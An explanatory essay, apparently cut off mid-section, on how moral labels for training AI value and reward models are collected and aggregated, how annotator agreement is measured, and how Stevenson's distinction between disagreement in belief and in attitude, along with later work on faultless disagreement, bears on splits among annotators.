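# Disagreement in attitude and disagreement in belief among moral annotators

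## How moral labels are collected and how they come to conflict

A moral annotator is a person whom researchers pay or ask to judge actions or texts, most often short descriptions of something a person did. Each verdict, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", is recorded as a moral label. AI developers collect thousands of these labels and train models on them so that the models can output verdicts on unlabelled actions. Because any one annotator may be careless, developers usually send each item to several, who often contradict each other. How developers should handle these conflicts depends on what the annotators disagree about. Long before developers trained models on moral labels, the philosopher C. L. Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief (over how things are) from disagreement in attitude (over what to favour).

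The running example is a made-up item in which a parent secretly reads a fifteen-year-old's messages. Of ten annotators, six label the parent's action wrong and four label it not wrong. Nobody leaves a comment, so the developer has only the ten labels.

### What annotators see and answer

An annotator gets an item, a question and a fixed set of answers, usually with instructions. The question varies a good deal between datasets. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, asked crowd workers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does something not clearly wrong, then had other workers relabel the scenarios. On that wording, an annotator who merely has doubts about an action should label it not clearly wrong. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, paired each described action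 with an image and asked, "How morally acceptable is this action in this context?", with answers from 1 to 5. In *Scruples* (2020), five workers compared two actions and each picked the less ethical one. All five judged it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

A small change in how a question is framed can change annotators' answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some annotators said whether an outfit matched a description and others said whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. Annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke the dress code than to say that it had the features the dress code prohibits.

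Researchers use instructions to try to limit the assumptions and standards that annotators bring to an item. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) required annotators to judge each scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances, add no hypothetical facts, and leave law and etiquette aside unless directly relevant. These instructions would stop an annotator from inventing a drug dealer among the fifteen-year-old's contacts, but annotators could still disagree about what circumstances are ordinary in a family with a teenager. Researchers may also press for a firm answer. For *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), about a hundred annotators, most of them in the United States, labelled scenarios at 15 dollars an hour. They could answer "unsure", but the researchers asked them to choose definite answers as far as possible, even though many of the scenarios were ambiguous by design.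 The resulting labels do not show how hard the annotators found each choice.

### From labels to a trained model

Most training methods take one target per item, so developers aggregate the labels, combining them into a single label or score. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the common rules are a majority vote for yes-or-no questions and an average for rating scales. A majority vote labels the parent item "wrong", the same label it would get if all ten annotators had condemned it. An average, with "wrong" counted as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, gives 0.6. A developer can also train on a soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer, here 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "not wrong".

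Some developers discard items on which annotators split. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut cases, so they discarded scenarios on which the relabelling workers agreed too little. Their longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and they kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement. The parent item, at 60 per cent, falls well below that threshold. They also gathered about a thousand contested posts and tested whether a model's uncertainty could separate these from the clear-cut ones. The best of three language models scored 69 per cent on a measure where guessing gives 50. The models date from 2020, and the test does not show whether the filtering caused the low score.

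The term "value model" can describe a model that has learned from such data to output verdicts or scores on how morally acceptable an action or text is. In the simplest version of training, the developer gives the model a scenario, compares its output with the aggregated label, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference, repeating this over many thousands of scenarios. A reward model is a value model whose scores are used to train another model. If the other model is a chatbot, it produces several replies, the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring replies more likely. How the developer handled the four dissenting labels can therefore affect how the chatbot behaves.

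Scores can be derived from comparisons instead of ratings. For one part of their dataset, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. They then trained a model to give every scenario s a number U(s), using the loss −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the scenario that the workers ranked higher and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large when the model scores the pair in the wrong order and shrinks towards zero as U(s₁) − U(s₂) grows. Developers commonly fit reward models with the same formula, using a preferred and a rejected reply instead of two scenarios.

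### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave the same label. Ten annotators make 45 pairs. On the parent item, six annotators chose "wrong" and four chose "not wrong", so 15 pairs agree on "wrong", 6 agree on "not wrong", and 24 disagree. An even split would produce 25 disagreeing pairs, so a six-to-four split is nearly as divided as ten people can be.

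Plain percentages mislead when one label is rare. The computational linguist Artstein gives the case of a text of over 19,000 words and symbols in which about 200 belong to the category that annotators are looking for. Two annotators could each mark a completely different 200 and still agree on 98 per cent of the text. Researchers therefore prefer coefficients that subtract the agreement chance would produce. One of the most general is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

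α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed among the labels on the same item and Dₑ is the disagreement to expect if chance had dealt the labels out to the items. Perfect agreement gives 1. Labels that match no better than chance give 0, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce, whether from a systematic clash or from a small sample.

Krippendorff gives an example with two judges, Meg and Owen, who each mark ten items 0 or 1. They match on six items and differ on four, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.4. Their twenty marks contain fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two marks drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095, which means that their 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

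Alpha describes a batch of items, so it changes with the batch. For the parent item alone it is exactly 0, because the observed and expected disagreement are equal. If the same ten people also label two more items, one that all of them call wrong and one that all of them call not wrong, alpha rises to about 0.65, even though their labels for the parent item haven't changed. A dataset full of easy cases will therefore seem to have more agreement than a dataset of hard ones.

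The coefficient also does not depend on who gave which label. If ten items each split six to four, alpha is −0.1 whether the same four people dissent every time or the dissenters change at random from item to item. A developer who sees only the coefficient cannot tell the first pattern, which looks like two camps, from the second, which looks like noise.

### The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus

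Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*, collected 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, Hurricane Sandy and the 2016 US presidential election. Annotators marked which moral concerns each tweet expressed, choosing from five pairs of virtue and vice (care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation), or marked it as nonmoral. The paper reports thirteen annotators, all trained undergraduate research assistants, with at least three labelling each tweet. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) reports twenty-three annotators for the same corpus and between three and eight sets of labels per tweet.

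Hoover and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is closely related to alpha and likewise equals 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all categories together, kappa ranged from 0.16 for the All Lives Matter tweets to 0.38 for the Black Lives Matter tweets. It varied more for single categories. Loyalty reached 0.64 in the Black Lives Matter tweets, while authority was at −0.01 in tweets about the Baltimore protests. Kappa is low partly because most categories are rare. Correcting for rarity and for uneven use of the labels raises the overall range to 0.20–0.52. Ren and colleagues, using Krippendorff's alpha, also found low to moderate agreement, with the lowest for authority, loyalty and purity.

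Aggregation hides much of this disagreement. Hoover and colleagues counted a category as present when at least half of a tweet's annotators had marked it, so two out of four was enough. Most of the election tweets had four annotators. Among the "majority" labels for tweets in that set with an even number of annotators, about 61 per cent came from an exact tie.

These annotators, however, judged which values a tweet expressed, not whether anyone had acted wrongly. Hoover and colleagues give the example of a tweet that calls everything going on with abortion reprehensible. The tweet is probably a complaint about rights if a secular liberal wrote it, and about the sanctity of life if a conservative Christian did. Two annotators with identical views on abortion could therefore label that tweet differently. The corpus is good evidence that trained people disagree when they label moral content,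 but weaker evidence that their moral views differ. The pool was also fairly uniform, with ten of the thirteen annotators describing themselves as at least slightly liberal.

In other datasets, the same people answer a factual or interpretive question and also give a verdict. For *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), 57 students, activists and researchers labeled 2,094 YouTube comments about celebrities in disgrace. Alpha averaged 0.50 on whether a comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or stayed neutral, but 0.22 on how unacceptable the comment was. The gap may not be entirely due to moral disagreement, because the first question had three options and the second had a four-step scale. The contrast was sharper in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), where three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas with the consequences written out. Their kappa was 0.92 on what would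 benefit the person described, but only about 0.32 to 0.36 on which action to choose.

The level of agreement among annotators does not show whether the question they answered was moral or factual. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 rules of thumb about conduct, with fifty annotators on each. The annotators had estimated what share of people would agree with each rule, which is a factual question about public opinion, and their alpha was −0.032. Park and colleagues asked an openly moral question and got 0.74. Their scenarios ranged from plainly bad to plainly fine, which raises alpha, and their version of the coefficient penalises near misses on the five-point scale only lightly. Their software also asked annotators to reconfirm any rating that differed from a model's prediction by a point or more, which may have pulled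 some ratings together.

### Where a split can come from

Behind the six and the four there may be any of the following:

- An annotator who thinks the parent acted wrongly clicks "not wrong" by accident, or has stopped paying attention.
- An annotator misses the word "secretly" and judges a parent who reads the messages with the child's knowledge.
- One annotator assumes that a stranger has been contacting the child, and another assumes that the messages are gossip between school friends.
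- One annotator calls any regrettable act "wrong", and another keeps the word for acts that deserve blame.
- Two annotators picture the same family and use "wrong" in the same sense, but one cares more about the child's privacy and the other about the parent's duty to protect.

A single split can combine these causes. Of the four annotators who answered "not wrong", one may have slipped, one may have imagined a stranger, and two may simply side with the parent, but the dataset holds the same label for all four. A standing conflict is one that remains once slips, misreadings and factual differences are removed. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) reports something like this. Its annotators judged actions set in pictured scenes and diverged on about half of some 2,200 situations, which the paper attributes largely to the variability of moral reasoning across cultures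 and perspectives. The divergence alone does not establish that cause, since inattention or a different reading of the picture would produce the same labels.

A developer can handle the split over the parent in three ways. The first is to regard it as error, with at least one side wrong, and train the model on the right answer. The second is to average the labels into a single verdict or score for the whole group. The third, which its advocates call perspectivism, is to keep the annotators' labels separate through training and evaluation, so that the model represents the conflict.

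## Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

Suppose Ruth is one of the six annotators who labelled the parent's action wrong, and Tom is one of the four who labelled it not wrong. Ruth may think the parent was merely curious while Tom thinks the parent had seen signs of danger, and these beliefs cannot both be true. Or they may hold the same beliefs about the family, but Ruth disapproves of what the parent did and Tom approves of it. C. L. Stevenson developed this distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude in a 1937 paper, a 1944 book and a 1948 essay. He argued that moral disputes usually involve both kinds, and that disagreement in attitude is what makes them moral disputes.

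### Stevenson's distinction

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson argued that disagreement about what is good need not be like disagreement in the sciences, where one person believes what another disbelieves. If one person wants to go to the cinema tonight, the other wants to go to the symphony, and each keeps trying to win the other over, they disagree in an ordinary sense, though neither has to say anything the other thinks false. Stevenson came to this distinction through a problem with a view he attributed to Thomas Hobbes, that "this is good" means "I desire this". On that view, someone who answers "no, it isn't good" means only "I don't desire it". Both speakers could then be telling the truth about themselves, yet people do disagree about what is good.

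On Stevenson's view, which philosophers call emotivism, people use moral words mainly to express their own attitudes and to influence those of their hearers. When one person says "this is good" and another answers "no, it's bad", each is trying to change the other's attitude. In 1937 Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest". He later replaced "interest" with "attitude", which he thought clearer, and used it for any disposition to be for or against something, such as love, hate, approval or disapproval.

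*Ethics and Language* (1944) describes two people choosing a restaurant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, they want to dine together, but one wants music and the other wants quiet. Their dispute comes from their preferences and will end when they both want to go to the same place. In a clearer example from the book, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway.

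Stevenson's 1948 essay, reprinted in *Facts and Values* (1963), has the fullest definitions. Two people disagree in belief when one believes p, the other believes not-p or something incompatible with p, and neither is content to let the other's belief go unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one has a favourable attitude to something, the other has an unfavourable or less favourable attitude to it, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude unchanged. Because a less favourable attitude is enough, two annotators who rate an action 3 and 5 out of 5 for acceptability could disagree in attitude even though neither condemns it.

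Disagreement in attitude is easily confused with disagreement about attitudes. Stevenson imagines two men who dispute whether most voters will favour a proposed tax. They disagree about a matter of fact that a good enough poll would settle, and both might loathe the tax. Stevenson compares them to people who have opposed beliefs about head colds but do not therefore have opposed head colds. In the dataset that Galarnyk and colleagues analysed, annotators estimated what share of the public would accept a rule of thumb. Their estimates conflicted badly, but this was a disagreement in belief, like that of the two men, and it does not show what the annotators themselves favoured.

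*Classical Emotivism* (Oya, 2019) explains that Stevenson also needed the distinction to separate emotivism from subjectivism. A subjectivist holds that "X is good" states that the speaker approves of X. If that were right, Ruth's label would report her own attitude, and Tom could refute it only by showing that she doesn't disapprove of what the parent did. He could not contradict it by saying what he thinks of the parent. An emotivist says that Ruth's label expresses her disapproval without reporting it, so Tom can oppose the label by expressing an opposing attitude.

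### When a moral dispute ends

Stevenson's main example in 1948 is a dispute over pay. A union representative says the workers ought to get more, and the company's representative says they ought not. The two disagree in attitude and may well disagree in belief too, perhaps about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. Stevenson argues that the attitudes nevertheless dominate the argument.

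The attitudes determine which facts are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even though it is true, because it is unlikely to change what either side now wants. The attitudes also determine when the argument is over. If the company comes to accept the higher wage but still doubts the union's figures on the cost of living, the union will be content to drop the subject. But if the two sides agree on every figure and the company still opposes the rise, neither side will think that anything has been settled. They may look for new facts, play on each other's emotions, go to arbitration or give up hope of a peaceful solution.

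The example suits Stevenson's conclusion rather well, since a union negotiates to get higher wages and has no further use for the argument once it has them. Other moral discussions seem to fit it less well. If Tom came to condemn the parent only because he mistakenly believed that the parent had sold the messages to a newspaper, he and Ruth would agree in attitude, but she would probably still want to correct him. Stevenson could answer that the moral dispute had ended and she was now pursuing a factual one. That reply is consistent, but it makes his claim depend partly on what one chooses to call the moral dispute. Stevenson conceded that the wage example involves unusually uncompromising attitudes, and that people often discuss moral questions to work out their own attitudes as much as to change anyone else's.

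Evidence can still end a disagreement in attitude when it comes from a difference in belief. A child who learns that a live coal burns stops wanting to touch it, and adults' attitudes often depend on their beliefs in the same way. In the cinema example, one person mentions that Garbo is on at the Bijou and the other replies that Toscanini is conducting, each hoping to change what the other wants.

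But Stevenson thought that some disagreements might remain even after all the evidence was in. In the 1937 paper, two people argue over whether public relief for the poor would be good. Stevenson supposes that they discover all its consequences and still disagree, because one is sympathetic and the other cold, or because one is poor and unemployed and the other rich. No rational method would then settle the matter, though the sympathetic one might still sway the other by describing the suffering of the poor vividly enough. In the 1948 essay, Stevenson is more guarded. He says that two people could, logically, share every relevant belief, make no error of reasoning and still differ through temperament, upbringing or social position, but he declines to say how likely this is. The argument therefore shows that a lasting conflict of attitude could exist among annotators, but how many splits in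 a given dataset are of that kind is an empirical question.

### Disagreeing with someone one has never met

Stevenson's definitions fit annotators badly in one respect. Both definitions require that neither party be content to leave the other as they are, but Ruth has never heard of Tom. She labels the parent item and goes on to the next. Read literally, the definitions imply that Ruth and Tom do not disagree in attitude, and that they would not disagree in belief even if one thought the child was fifteen and the other thought the child was five.

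The philosopher Michael Ridge (2013) objected to Stevenson's requirement that disagreement involve a desire to change the other party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge holds that two people can disagree without either knowing that the other exists. He therefore separates Stevenson's own account from a simpler "Stevensonian" one that drops the requirement. On the simpler account, people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and they disagree in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. Most later philosophers have used this account.

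The philosophers Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne drew a distinction in 2009 that explains why both accounts have some appeal. To disagree can mean to have a disagreement, which is an activity, or to be in disagreement, which is a state. In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) gives the example of the ancient Greeks and the ancient Indians, who were in disagreement about whether to burn or bury the dead before any traveller had told either people about the other. The activity can also occur without the state, as when two people argue because of a misunderstanding or one of them plays devil's advocate. MacFarlane regards the state as more basic because people who have a disagreement must at least think they are in disagreement.

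The encyclopedia article argues that Stevenson knew the difference but cared more about the activity, because he wanted to understand how people deal with moral problems. The 1944 book offers decent evidence for this reading. It requires only that one party have a motive for changing the other, and it describes people who differ in attitude but do not argue because they are timid, aloof or short of time. Stevenson adds that such people may later acquire reasons to argue, and he describes the argument as changing their *disagreement* into agreement, which implies that they already disagreed before anyone spoke.

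So Ruth and Tom can disagree without arguing with each other. Annotators who work alone do none of the things Stevenson describes people doing in a moral argument, such as offering facts, hearing the other side's reasons and being moved by them. When a developer finds a six-to-four split, nobody has yet tried to resolve the disagreement, and five minutes of conversation might have been enough.

### Two tests for a clash of attitudes

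Once the definition no longer requires a wish to change the other party, it depends entirely on the clash of attitudes, and it is not obvious what such a clash is. MacFarlane offers two tests.

In the first sense, noncotenability, Ruth disagrees with Tom's attitude if she could not coherently adopt it without giving up some attitude she now has. The test covers beliefs as well as likes and dislikes, and it is easy to meet. Two weather forecasters who put the chance of rain at 70 and 80 per cent meet it, since neither could adopt the other's degree of confidence and keep their own. Two people also meet it if one likes Bob and the other hates him, even if they believe all the same things about him.

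MacFarlane points out, however, that noncotenable attitudes can be harmonious. Suppose Jane prefers Bob's company to everyone else's, and Bob feels the same way about hers. Neither could coherently adopt the other's preference and keep their own, but their preferences do not conflict. The second test, preclusion of joint satisfaction, is therefore closer to Stevenson's idea of attitudes that cannot both be satisfied. On this test, Ruth disagrees with Tom's attitude if satisfying his would rule out satisfying hers.

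MacFarlane separates the tests with two cases about a cupcake. In the first, two people each want to eat the only cupcake on the table. Their desires have the same content, "to eat that cupcake", so either could adopt the other's desire without changing their mind, but only one can get what they want. In the second, one person wants to eat only the frosting and another only the cake beneath it. No one could coherently have both desires at once, but the two people can share the cupcake and both get what they want.

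The cases depend on how the content of a desire is described. MacFarlane takes it to be something to do, such as eating the cupcake, which is the same whoever has the desire. If the content includes the person, so that Alvin wants *Alvin* to eat the cupcake and Melvin wants *Melvin* to eat it, the desires are no longer cotenable and the two tests give the same answer. MacFarlane leaves this dispute open and says the distinction does no harm even if the tests always agree.

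For Ruth and Tom, the answers depend on why they chose their labels. The table lists four possible explanations, each of which would lead Ruth to choose "wrong" and Tom to choose "not wrong".

| Ruth's and Tom's attitudes | Could Tom coherently adopt Ruth's attitude and keep his own? | Could any outcome satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants no parent to read a teenager's messages in secret. Tom wants worried parents to do it. | No | No |
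| Ruth wants to keep out of her own child's messages. Tom wants to read his own child's. | No | Yes |
| Ruth wants no parent to do it. Tom has thought about it and doesn't mind either way. | No | Yes |
| Ruth wants no parent to do it. Tom has no attitude to it at all. | Yes | Yes |

Ruth and Tom disagree in attitude by both tests only in the first row. The second row repeats the frosting and cake example, with two families in place of one cupcake. It is perhaps the least natural reading, because a person who calls an action wrong usually objects to other people doing it too. The third row resembles the disagreement between an atheist and an agnostic, which MacFarlane counts as a case of noncotenability. Tom would have to give up his settled indifference to share Ruth's objection, but he will not mind, whatever parents do. In the last row, Ruth and Tom do not disagree in attitude by either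 test, and only their labels conflict.

Annotators who give the same label can also have conflicting desires. Two separated parents of the same teenager might both answer "not wrong" while each wants to be the only one who reads the messages. Their desires would have the same content, like those of the two people who want the cupcake, but could not both be satisfied.

### Whether only beliefs can disagree

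One might object that these clashes are disagreements only if they rest on conflicting beliefs. Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023) call this the narrow view in *It's common sense* and complain that its supporters seldom argue for it. They cite a survey article on disagreement by Frances and Matheson, which treats any dispute over whether to do something as a dispute over whether the claim "we should do it" is true. On this approach, Ruth and Tom disagree only if Ruth believes that the parent should have left the messages alone and Tom believes otherwise.

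Kürthy and colleagues themselves describe a case that gives the narrow view some support. Two tennis players each propose that the other give up and let them win. Nothing could satisfy both players, but most people would call them opponents rather than say they disagreed. Counting any two attitudes that cannot both be satisfied as a disagreement therefore seems too broad to match ordinary usage.

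The way people speak also provides some support. MacFarlane observes that if one person says "I like this" and another replies "No, I don't like it", the "no" sounds out of place. It sounds fine in reply to "this is tasty", and so does "what you're saying is false". People who reply this way seem to be rejecting something the other person believes. MacFarlane concludes that noncotenable likings explain why people bother to argue about taste but not why they use "no" and "false" when they do. The same point applies to moral labels, since "wrong" and "not wrong" look like a claim and its negation. But it shows at most that moral disagreement involves beliefs as well as attitudes, not that attitudes cannot disagree.

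Kürthy and colleagues tested whether ordinary English speakers hold the narrow view. In their story, two friends, Buba and Kiki, live in a community that regards indecision as a terrible vice. When its members face equally good options, they pick one arbitrarily and form an intention to act on it, while still believing that the options are equally good. Buba and Kiki have decided to spend the evening together, and both think a film and a restaurant would be equally good. Buba arbitrarily settles on the film and Kiki on the restaurant, and each announces that they are unwilling to do anything else.

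Participants said whether Buba and Kiki disagreed about how to spend the evening, whether the friends had changed their view that the options were equally good, and whether they had ended up with different intentions. Of the 357 participants left after excluding those who failed questions about the story, 203 said that the friends' intentions differed but that their view of the options had not changed. If people counted only differences in belief as disagreement, these 203 should have denied that there was a disagreement. Instead, 173 of them (85 per cent) said that Buba and Kiki disagreed.

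A critic suggested that participants might have thought the friends had conflicting beliefs about what they *should* do. The researchers therefore ran a second study, in which the story said that people in this community don't think the option they picked should be pursued over the other. Of the 300 participants who thought the friends had different intentions but had not changed their views about what should be done, 245 (82 per cent) still said that the friends disagreed. In both studies, participants who thought the friends had changed their views were less likely to say that they disagreed, the opposite of what the narrow view predicts. This result may mean little, because those participants had contradicted the story and were perhaps not reading it closely.

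The researchers also considered whether participants were using "disagree" loosely because they had no other way to report the clash. In the first study, they let some participants say that the intentions differed before asking about disagreement, but this made no detectable difference. Both studies excluded about a third of their recruits based on comprehension questions, and both used a single story in a single language. Still, the majorities are too large for the narrow view to count as common sense.

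The story of Buba and Kiki gives only limited support to the further claim that Ruth and Tom disagree in attitude. Expressivists, the philosophical descendants of emotivists, hold that moral judgements are attitudes or plans. On one version, "murder is wrong" might express a plan to feel guilty if one commits murder and to blame others who do. Kürthy and colleagues point out that their story is an easy case for such a view because the two friends are making a plan together, and the evening cannot go ahead until one of them gives way. The case is harder when people make different plans and act independently, as Ruth and Tom do if each deals with their own children. The studies were also about intentions, and the researchers say that desires and emotions still need testing.

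Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2017) had earlier argued, in *A normative theory of disagreement*, that people disagree when their differing attitudes imply, given some common project, that at least one of them has reason to change their mind. On this account, the tennis players do not disagree, because they have no common project that requires them to want the same winner. Whether annotators with differing attitudes disagree depends on whether labelling a dataset is a common project or only a job that many people do separately.

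### Whether calling something wrong conveys disapproval

Everything so far has assumed that an annotator who chooses "wrong" is against the action. Stevenson thought that calling an action wrong and being against it were closely connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in his 1944 book he imagines a man who grants that what he did was wrong and, for that reason, is more in favour of doing it again. Stevenson expected people to doubt that the man really agreed with them, and to suspect him of mocking their conventions.

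Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, tested a version of this thought experimentally. They began with a puzzle associated with the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It's raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could be true, yet it is absurd to say, because anyone who states that it is raining conveys that they believe it. If calling something wrong conveys disapproval in the same way, "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound equally absurd. Jack Woods had argued in 2014 that moral sentences of this kind are generally acceptable, and that this is a serious problem for expressivism.

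In each of four studies, participants read sixteen sentences and said whether each made sense. The researchers compared sentences about the speaker ("but I don't disapprove of it") with sentences about somebody else ("but Bill doesn't disapprove of it"), which should make sense. A participant might reject a sentence only because they could not imagine anyone failing to disapprove of murder, so the sentences also dealt with volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified "what she did".

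In the preliminary study, people found "Murder is wrong but I don't think that it is wrong" odd, and the researchers found no difference in oddness between "wrong" and an ordinary descriptive word, "common". In Study 1, the researchers replaced "think" with "disapprove". Participants were less willing to accept the sentence about the speaker than the one about Bill, as Stevenson would have expected, but the gap was smaller than it was for "think". Their rate of accepting "wrong but I don't disapprove" did not differ detectably from chance.

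The other two studies tested possible explanations. Participants may have taken "wrong" to mean "usually wrong", which would leave room for exceptions that the speaker doesn't mind. Study 2 added "under any circumstance" to the sentences, and the gap between the speaker and Bill did not change detectably. Participants may also have taken the speaker to be reporting other people's standards, as a visitor might by saying "around here, eating pork is wrong". To prevent that reading, Study 3 added "that's my opinion". The gap grew, and participants accepted the sentences about the speaker less often than chance, but the effect was still weaker than for "think".

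These results support a moderately strong link between "wrong" and disapproval, with two cautions. In the first three studies, the researchers excluded between 39 and 47 per cent of participants for failing to respond to Moore's puzzle in the expected way, so the findings describe people who are fairly sensitive to this kind of oddity. The participants were also judging sentences, and the results may not carry over to annotators, who click "wrong" on a form. Doing that involves less than telling somebody that they acted wrongly, and there is no hearer present to influence.

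The third study is the most useful for interpreting labels. "Wrong" is better evidence of disapproval when people make clear that they are giving their own opinion, so a developer who wants attitudes should ask annotators for their own view. An annotator who is trying to match the other annotators, or to apply the standards in the instructions, may well call an action wrong without being against it. Stevenson held that moral judgements express beliefs as well as attitudes, and that these beliefs vary from speaker to speaker; he denied that moral words are purely emotive like "alas" or "hurrah". Even if Ruth's label expresses disapproval, it may also rest on a factual belief that Tom rejects.

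Tom's label is harder to interpret. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén note that "murder is not wrong" does not convey that the speaker disapproves of murder, but they did not test whether it conveys approval. Nothing in ordinary usage suggests that it must, since people call many things not wrong without wanting anyone to do them. Tom may approve of what the parent did, tolerate it or have no attitude to it. He could also have conflicting attitudes, which Stevenson regarded as a kind of disagreement with oneself. When a developer codes "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0, the six "wrong" labels and the four "not wrong" labels look like equal and opposite votes, but the six are much better evidence of opposition to the parent than the four are of support.

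## Whether two people can disagree and neither be mistaken

Suppose Ruth and Tom have both read the item carefully, picture the same family and use "wrong" in the same sense, but Ruth still condemns what the parent did and Tom still doesn't. Perhaps neither has made a mistake and they simply have different attitudes. Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. Most people would say that these occur, at least about food and art, but a short proof appears to show that they are impossible.

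### Kölbel's proof

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) gives the standard definition of a faultless disagreement, in which one thinker believes a claim p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the paintings well, and perhaps each would be making a mistake if she changed her mind. Kölbel does not think every dispute about taste is faultless. If Bob thinks Grace Kelly was prettier than Mai Zetterling only because he has forgotten what Zetterling looked like, he has made an ordinary mistake.

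The proof needs two principles. The first, the equivalence schema, is that it is true that p if and only if p. It follows that if p, then it is not true that not-p, and that if not-p, then it is not true that p. The second, which Kölbel labels (T), is that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true. Let p be the claim that the parent acted wrongly.

1. Ruth believes that p. (Assumption)
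2. Tom believes that not-p. (Assumption)
3. Suppose that p.
4. Then it is not true that not-p. (From 3 and the equivalence schema)
5. So Tom has made a mistake. (From 2, 4 and T)
6. Suppose instead that not-p.
7. Then it is not true that p. (From 6 and the equivalence schema)
8. So Ruth has made a mistake. (From 1, 7 and T)
9. Either Ruth or Tom has made a mistake. (From 3 to 8)

Lines 1 and 2 describe the disagreement. Lines 3 to 5 show what follows if the parent acted wrongly, and lines 6 to 8 show what follows if the parent did not. Line 9 combines the results, since one supposition or the other must hold. The argument doesn't depend on who Ruth and Tom are or what p is about, so it applies equally to disagreements about sardines, paintings and the number of chairs in a room.

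The conclusion is weaker than it sounds. By "mistake," Kölbel means only that there is a reason not to hold the belief, which other reasons might outweigh. A mistake in this sense need not involve carelessness, and the proof does not identify who is mistaken.

### Where the views part company

Anyone who wants to resist line 9, or to live with it, has a limited number of options.

| View | Do Ruth and Tom disagree about p? | Must one be mistaken? | Response to the proof |
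|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes | Accepts it |
| Each speaker talks about their own standard | No | No | Denies that lines 1 and 2 describe the case |
| Simple expressivism | No, though their attitudes clash | No | Denies that lines 1 and 2 describe the case |
| Sophisticated expressivism | Yes | Yes, if Kölbel is right | Rejects the talk of truth, but faces a version without it |
| Relativism about truth | Yes | No | Replaces (T) |

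Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone feels about them, can accept the proof. Kölbel objects that a realist about taste who says no more than this cannot explain why people treat a dispute over the taste of sardines differently from a dispute over how many people are in the room. A milder realist adds that both parties may have considered enough of the evidence and reasoned correctly, even though one of them has a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling because it is hard to see how someone who overlooked nothing relevant and reasoned flawlessly could arrive at a falsehood.

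The philosopher Crispin Wright tried to weaken the result by using intuitionist logic, which lacks the principle that either p or not-p must hold. Without that principle, the step to line 9 fails. But a variant of the proof doesn't use the principle. It starts by assuming that neither Ruth nor Tom is mistaken. If p, Tom is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption, so not-p. But then Ruth is mistaken, which also contradicts the assumption. Wright can therefore avoid concluding that one of them is mistaken, but he still cannot say that neither is.

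Another way out is to deny that Ruth and Tom contradict each other. Perhaps by "wrong" each of them means "forbidden by the standards I accept". Both could then be right, as on the view Stevenson attributed to Hobbes, but only because they are talking about different things. Kölbel adds an objection based on changes of mind. Suppose he believes on Monday that Matisse is the better painter and also that he prefers Matisse. By Wednesday, after looking at more paintings, he thinks the first belief was false but the second was true, since he did prefer Matisse on Monday. If the two beliefs had the same content, he could not coherently think this.

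A defender of this view might reply that everyone in a conversation shares the standard, so people who talk to each other can contradict each other. MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, answers that people can disagree without being in the same conversation. He can overhear ten-year-olds calling a knock-knock joke funny and think they are wrong, though they don't know he is there. Annotators always disagree in this way, without talking to each other. If "wrong" refers to a standard shared by the people in a conversation, then Ruth and Tom, who have never spoken, have no shared standard to disagree about.

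### Expressivists and the word "true"

Expressivists might hope to avoid the proof because it relies on truth. They could say that if Ruth's judgement is an attitude, it is neither true nor false, so the two principles do not apply to it. Kölbel thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. On A. J. Ayer's simple version of expressivism, moral statements have no logical relations to one another, so Tom's statement does not contradict Ruth's and the two do not disagree under Kölbel's definition. Stevenson would say that they disagree in attitude, but this does not meet the definition, which requires one party to judge that p and the other that not-p.

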